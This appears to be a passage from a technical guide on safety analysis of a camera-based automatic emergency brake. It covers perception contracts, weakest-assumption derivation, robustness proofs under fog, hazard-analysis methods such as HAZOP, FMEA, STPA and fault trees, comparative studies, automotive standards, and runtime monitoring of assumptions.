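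Computing power is no longer the main obstacle for networks of this size. Nine tools in the 2026 competition solved all 60 problems about the taxiing system. Another test is closer to the emergency brake. A generator network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN proved that the two distances agree closely enough in 8 cases and refuted it in 12, with one case open. But a refutation doesn't show which network is wrong, because the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

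A team can test the assumption with real pictures it did not use for training. For each picture, the team searches for the generator inputs that reproduce it most closely, then checks whether the controller gives nearly the same command for the real and generated versions. If pictures from wet evenings, for example, have no close match, the proof doesn't cover wet evenings.

### Bounding the error with a perception contract

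The team can avoid modelling images by modelling only the perception system's errors. A perception contract assigns to each true state a set of estimates that the perception system may produce. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines the contract relative to a safe set, which is a set of states that the controlled system should never leave. The contract must contain the real perception system's estimates in at least some environments, a condition called conformance. The controlled system must also stay in the safe set whenever the estimates obey the contract.

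Suppose the fusion step has to rely on the camera network's estimate of the distance to a pedestrian. The brake controller applies full braking at the first picture with an estimate of 16 m or less. At 50 km/h, the car needs 12 m to stop and travels 1.4 m between pictures. In the worst case, one estimate is just above 16 m and the car gets 1.4 m closer before the next. If the network overestimates by at most e metres, the car is then at least 16 − e − 1.4 m away, so it can stop if e is no more than 2.6 m. An underestimate only makes the car brake earlier, so a contract for this hazard can allow larger underestimates, but a contract for unnecessary braking would need to limit them too.

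Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, construct such bounds in a similar order. They first learn the average estimate for each true state from data. They then analyse the control program to choose a set of estimates around that average, with a size and shape that keep the system safe, and check the result with CBMC, a program analysis tool. Finally, they measure how well the set matches the real perception system's outputs.

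The bound is derived from the safety requirement, so the real network may not meet it. Researchers have built perception contracts for lane keeping and automated landing, for example in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), but whether a network meets its contract has to be tested empirically. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* checks conformance on recorded inputs and outputs because the perception system depends on its environment in too complex a way for a proof. The proof about the car is exact, but its main premise, that the network meets the bound, is a statistical estimate that is valid only if the recorded data match the car's operational profile.

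Even a high conformance rate can leave many approaches outside the proof. If 99% of estimates satisfy the contract and violations are independent, the estimates from all 50 pictures in a five-second approach will satisfy it only about 60% of the time. The proof doesn't apply to the other 40% of approaches, although many of them will end safely. If the violations cluster, the proof may apply to nearly 99% of approaches, but the rest may contain long runs of bad estimates. The team should therefore report conformance per approach as well as per picture, and separately for conditions such as fog.

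### Deriving the weakest assumption

A contract may require more accuracy than is needed for safety. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead compute the weakest assumption about perception that keeps the system safe. They first check the controller and dynamics with perfect perception, which exposes any faults unrelated to the network. They then build a diagram of how the system responds to every possible sequence of estimates, with an error state for violations of the safety property. Finally, they remove the error state and every transition to it, which leaves a diagram of the permitted sequences.

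The theorem is that the complete system is safe if and only if the perception component satisfies this assumption, so judging components by the assumption would neither reject any that are good enough nor accept any that are not.

When the pedestrian steps out 18 m ahead of the car, the camera takes five pictures while the car can still stop, and one detection is enough to start braking. The weakest assumption that ensures the car stops in time is that the network detects her in at least one of the five pictures. This assumption allows up to four misses, in any order, and doesn't require them to be independent.

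The team still has to measure how often the network meets the assumption. It needs recorded five-picture sequences for this, because the single-picture miss rate doesn't show whether misses persist.

For TaxiNet, assuming that every estimate falls in the correct range would be useless, because many estimates from the test pictures fell outside it. The weakest assumption permits errors that the controller can correct in time. However, *Refining Perception Contracts* points out that this kind of analysis ignores the actual perception component, so it can produce an assumption that no available camera network meets.

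The guarantee also depends on the model of the dynamics. If the road is icy and the car needs 15 m to stop, only the first three pictures come early enough. A network that first detects the pedestrian in the fourth picture would satisfy the assumption, but the car would still hit her.

### Small pixel changes and fog

A correct proof can still fail to cover the hazard. Suppose a team proves that the camera network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range, or one grey level. Light fog replaces part of the light from an object with its own. If a dark coat has a brightness of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fog with a brightness of 0.9 replaces a tenth of its light, the coat's brightness rises to 0.18, a change of about 20 grey levels. The proof therefore doesn't cover even light fog.

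Allowing every pixel to change by 20 grey levels would include this fog, but also many patterns of noise that no weather produces. The network may fail on some of those, and the verifier would then refute the property without showing whether the network fails in fog. A better property varies only the density of the fog. For a fixed picture, each pixel's brightness then changes linearly as the fog replaces more of its light, which a verifier can handle easily. This still assumes that real fog follows the formula, which it often doesn't, because distant objects fade more than close ones and headlights create glare.

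*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) also criticizes pixel-based bounds for failing to capture the simple structure of many real effects. It models geometric changes to the image explicitly and uses them to bound the reachable states. This approach suits changes in camera position better than changes in weather.

Even when a property describes a realistic change, it may cover only a very small range of that change. One test in the 2026 competition concerns a camera that moves or rotates indoors, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems. The movements are as small as 0.00001 m, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

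A network can also be locally robust and still be wrong. Local robustness requires only that the network give the same answer to similar pictures, so a network that always reports an empty road is perfectly robust. If the camera network misses a man in a dark coat, a robustness proof around that picture shows only that it would also miss him in slightly different pictures. To prove correctness, the team has to state the correct answer in the property, which it can do only for pictures that somebody has labelled. A proof about 10,000 labelled pictures covers only a small neighbourhood around each one, and a picture of the next pedestrian will almost certainly be outside all of them.

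## Choosing and combining the methods for one system

A proof provides the strongest guarantee about the emergency brake, but only for pictures and roads that someone has described mathematically. A HAZOP doesn't need a mathematical description, but it can't give a failure rate. A team therefore has to choose methods based on the questions it needs to answer and the assumptions it can support.

| Method | What it can express | Assumption it adds | Evidence the assumption needs | Sign that it has failed |
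|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | deviations at each step of the design or training process | the team can state what it intended | a measurable limit for each intention | an incident that matches no row |
| FMEA | ranked failure modes of a part or process step | the team can rate each failure separately | test results behind each occurrence rating | retraining improves one row and worsens another |
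| STPA | dangerous commands, even when nothing is broken | the control diagram includes every relevant controller and route | a review by the people who operate and update the system | an incident through a route missing from the diagram |
| Fault tree | combinations of causes and the probability of the hazard | causes are independent, or the tree lists what they share | tests of both sensors on the same encounters | joint misses exceed the product of the separate rates |
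| Causal Bayesian network | dependent causes and the effect of changing one | the arrows are right and no common cause is missing | data for every table entry and a test that changes a condition | wrong predictions in a new region or after a change |
| Reliability estimate | failures per encounter or per hour | tests are independent and follow the operational profile | a usage log and tests from many separate drives | failures cluster, or the mix of conditions shifts |
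| Probabilistic model checking | the effect of a sequence of errors | the next error depends only on the modelled state | recordings in their original order | longer runs of misses than the model predicts |
| Reachability proof | every behaviour within a stated set | the set and the vehicle model cover reality | recorded errors and braking tests that stay within the bounds | a recorded estimate or movement outside them |

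The earlier methods are still needed alongside the later ones. A Markov chain can show how missed pictures add up to a collision, but not that annotators labelled wheelchair users as background.

### When to stop

A team should make a stronger assumption only if it has evidence for the assumption and a decision depends on the extra answer the assumption provides. The team doesn't need a probability for the wheelchair problem, because it would correct the labels whether they caused one missed pedestrian in a thousand or one in a million. But the choice between a second camera and a heated radar cover depends on how often both sensors miss the same pedestrian, and in what weather. The team can measure this by logging both sensors together, so a Bayesian network may be worth the effort.

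Sometimes a decision depends on an assumption that nobody can support yet. If the team has recorded only a dozen encounters in dense fog, a more elaborate model won't supply the missing data. The team can stage more encounters, or exclude dense fog from the operational design domain and make sure the car detects it.

Adding probabilities to an analysis can contribute little. *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association VDA, uses an event tree to analyze a wireless software update to a brake control unit. It assigns illustrative probabilities to the download, integrity check, installation and restart, multiplies them to get a 98.3% chance of success, and concludes that the biggest risks are in the last two steps. A team could have seen this without probabilities, since a failed download or integrity check leaves the old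 software running, while a failed restart can disable the control unit.

The same guide warns that software usually has no reliable failure probabilities, so the calculation in its own example is hard to defend. Although the guide treats AI models as software, the warning applies less to the camera network because a team can count the network's misses.

VDA also suggests when to stop applying most of the methods in its guide. A fault tree is complete when more detail brings no new insight, and a what-if workshop is complete when nobody finds new risks. Both criteria depend on the team's effort, so a tired team will meet them early. For HAZOP, the criterion is a full description of the function's details and behaviour, which nobody can give for a neural network that processes camera images. An analysis under ISO 21448 can finish once the team has planned its validation tests, so a reviewer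 should ask whether anyone has run them.

### What the comparative studies show

Sun, Li and Zio (2021) applied HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and FRAM to an automatic emergency brake. In FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, analysts describe how a system's functions depend on one another, for example through inputs, resources and timing, and then look for ordinary variations that become dangerous in combination. For instance, a slightly slow camera network and a slightly slow brake controller might each be acceptable but together make the car brake too late.

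*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) allows a rough comparison of effort. It reports three FMEA and three STPA analyses of a text-to-image system, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, on top of workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight developers and evaluators.

| Scope | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
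|---|---|---|
| preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries, but this doesn't mean they are equally good at finding hazards, because the researchers chose where to stop. They applied FMEA to only three of the seven steps in the film-maker's work, and STPA to only four of the six control actions in data preparation. The lead author also led both kinds of analysis, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other.

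The content of the lists is more informative. Both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text could remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. STPA also revealed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the engineers to build the filters. The FMEA examined the filtering steps one by one, while the STPA diagram included people and what they send each other. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA before FMEA, because changing how the parts of a system interact is often harder than changing a single part.

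In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) combined two methods for a robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. They first used SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. They then used STPA to analyse unsafe actions by radiographers and patients. Of the 27 requirements they revised or added, 13 came from SHARD alone, 7 from STPA alone and 7 from both.

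They believe that either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. That is plausible, but their numbers can't confirm it, because they deliberately left out of the STPA the technical faults that SHARD had already covered. Much of the difference between the two lists therefore comes from how they divided the work. Dividing the work this way is still a good idea for a team with limited time.

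None of these studies can show what share of the hazards a method finds, because nobody has a complete list to compare it with. Suppose two teams find 22 hazards each, with 10 on both lists, for a combined total of 34. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the overlap would suggest that there are about 48 hazards in all. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will think of obvious hazards such as fog and both may overlook others, such as pollen on the lens. Rismani and colleagues compared their results with the published literature instead, and acknowledge that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that have not happened. A longer list can also contain more trivial entries.

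Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies about managing the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and asked for their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The researchers concluded that the methods could provide suitable structure but would be difficult to fit into a fast-paced industry. They contrast their study with an earlier one in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine-learning systems. Only two of the 30 practitioners were engineers, and first reactions are weak evidence of how the methods would work in a real project.

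### One hazard in five documents

A team that combines methods has to pass results from one to the next. This example adds fog to the earlier case of a pedestrian who steps out 18 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The hazard passes through five documents. All figures are illustrative.

| Document | Entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| STPA worksheet | the brake controller does not provide the brake command when a pedestrian is in the car's path | braking that starts too late or stops too soon, which has separate entries |
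| Fault tree | the camera network does not detect her in time in fog | how many pictures "in time" allows |
| Reliability report | the network misses pedestrians in 20% of foggy pictures | the order of the misses and the density of the fog |
| Loop model | the car brakes too late if the network misses her in all five pictures | other speeds, distances and road surfaces |
| Requirement on the detector | in 99% of such encounters, the network detects her in at least one of five consecutive pictures | the reason for choosing five pictures and 99% |

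The first loss is easy to overlook. If the tree's top event is "no braking", nobody will calculate how often the car brakes too late or releases the brakes too soon. The team needs a tree for each of those entries, or a top event that covers all three, such as "the car does not stop before reaching the pedestrian".

The reliability report causes a larger error. Suppose the company accepts one failure in 10,000 encounters from this cause, and one encounter in 100 involves a pedestrian who steps out in fog. The brake can then fail in at most 1% of those encounters. An analyst who receives only the 20% figure and treats the misses as independent will calculate that the network misses all five pictures in 0.03% of encounters, well within the limit. If each miss is followed by another 80% of the time, the correct figure is 8%, eight times the limit. The testers may well have had recordings that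 showed these repeated misses, but they reported only a single percentage.

The final requirement is also easy to misuse. At 60 km/h, the highest speed in the car's operational design domain, the car needs 17.4 m to stop and travels 1.7 m between pictures, so only the picture taken at 18 m comes early enough. A detector could meet the five-picture requirement perfectly and still be useless in this encounter. It would be better to require detection before the car reaches its stopping distance, and to state the speeds and road surfaces for which the requirement holds. For any one set of conditions, about 300 separate encounters without a failure would support the 99% figure at 95% confidence.

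Handovers between companies lose information too. VDA recommends that a customer ask its supplier for a list of "assumptions of use" along with the risk analysis, compare those assumptions with the actual vehicle, and treat every difference as a new or modified risk. In its example, a sensor gives stable results up to 85 °C, but the car maker installs it where temperatures can reach 100 °C. Similarly, a camera supplier might have tested its network only in fog with at least 100 m of visibility. The car maker would then have to test it in denser fog or send the supplier a new requirement.

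### What the standards ask for

According to VDA's summary, developers following ISO 21448 define what the system should do and find scenarios in which it could be unsafe without a malfunction. They then assess the risks, plan measures against them, and show that the measures work, repeating the process as they learn more. VDA notes that the standard includes no quantitative risk analysis and relies on other methods, such as FMEA, for specific measures. Fog would appear in such an analysis, but the team would still have to choose a method for calculating how often it causes the system to miss a pedestrian.

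The non-binding guide rates 15 methods by their usefulness in each phase of a product's life and advises that a combination is often best. For safety-related projects, it provides a flow chart in which the team begins with an FMEA of the system's design. If the risk falls into one of the higher classes of ISO 26262, the team adds a fault tree and a safety analysis of the software. A final analysis checks that parts which should be independent are.

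The flow chart has no step for ISO 21448, which is a serious gap for a neural component. A team could complete every box for the emergency brake without asking how a camera network with no faults performs in fog. The guide recommends ISO 21448 elsewhere for systems that use sensors or machine learning. But its traffic sign recognition example refers only to ISO 26262 and a cybersecurity regulation, even though poor lighting, dirt and bad weather are among the main problems it covers.

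Two newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety and AI in all industries, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. No general document can give the miss rate of a particular network or the share of foggy encounters in a particular town, so the team has to justify those figures itself.

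### Watching the assumptions after release

An assumption that was true when the car went on sale can become false when the company enters a new market or retrains the network. The car can monitor some assumptions while it drives, and the limits of its operational design domain are the easiest to monitor. If the team tested the network only with at least 100 m of visibility, a separate sensor can measure visibility and the car can warn the driver when it drops below 100 m. This works only for conditions that the team has listed and a sensor can measure, which excludes cases such as a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume.

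The network's own uncertainty can provide another warning. Monte Carlo dropout estimates this uncertainty by running the network several times on the same picture, each time with a different random selection of units switched off. If the outputs vary widely, the result is doubtful. But a network that has learned to treat wheelchair users as background may classify the road as empty every time, so the car would get no warning.

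Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose combining both kinds of warning with a causal model of the risk. Their example is the object detector of a car that parks itself. The method has four steps:

1. Identify a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, and trace its causes in a fault tree.
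2. Link the causes to conditions that the car can measure, such as rain, fog, lighting and speed, and set limits for each.
3. Convert the tree into a Bayesian network, and add variables for the training data, the detector's uncertainty and the quality of its tests.
4. While the car is driving, enter the current conditions and calculate how much confidence the evidence deserves.

The score can therefore fall in heavy rain even if the detector's outputs look certain. The link to a fault tree also shows engineers why a condition matters. However, the score measures confidence in the safety evidence, so a score of 90% doesn't mean the detector misses 10% of pedestrians.

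Some details of the proposal need correction before a team could use it. A program refines the limits by learning rules from simulated drives, and some of the printed rules contradict each other. One excludes a set of conditions at speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another allows the same conditions above 56.64 km/h if rain is below a limit. The proposal also measures how well the training data cover relevant scenarios by the share of samples that show one, so ten thousand pictures of the same foggy street would get a perfect score.

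The conversion to a Bayesian network could also preserve an error from the fault tree. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance multiply the input probabilities at an AND gate, which again ignores shared causes such as fog. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which simulations or field data can later refine. Before a car relies on the score, the team should use recorded drives to check that the detector misses more objects when the score is low.

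The team can check other assumptions only with data from many cars. For each, it can choose a quantity to measure, a limit, and a person who must act when the quantity exceeds the limit. For the fault tree's AND gate, the quantity is the number of pedestrians that both sensors miss in a labelled sample of recordings. If that number exceeds the limit, the responsible engineer should withdraw the calculated probability and every decision that relied on it until the team has a new probability.

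### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a finished analysis of the brake could ask:

- Which decision depended on each calculated probability, and would a different value have changed it?
- Does every rate state whether it is per picture, per encounter or per hour, and for which roads and version of the network?
- Can the team trace each unsafe control action to a requirement that somebody has tested?
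- Where the analysis multiplies two probabilities, did anyone test the two parts on the same encounters?
- How many separate drives do the results for the worst conditions come from?
- What happens in the loop model if one miss makes the next more likely?
- Which real situations lie outside the set that a proof covers, and how does the car behave in them?
- Who maintains the control diagram when a supplier changes a part or the company releases an update?
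- When the car detects that it has left its operational design domain, what does it do, and could that response cause a hazard?
- Which assumptions will nobody be able to check after release, and who agreed to accept them?
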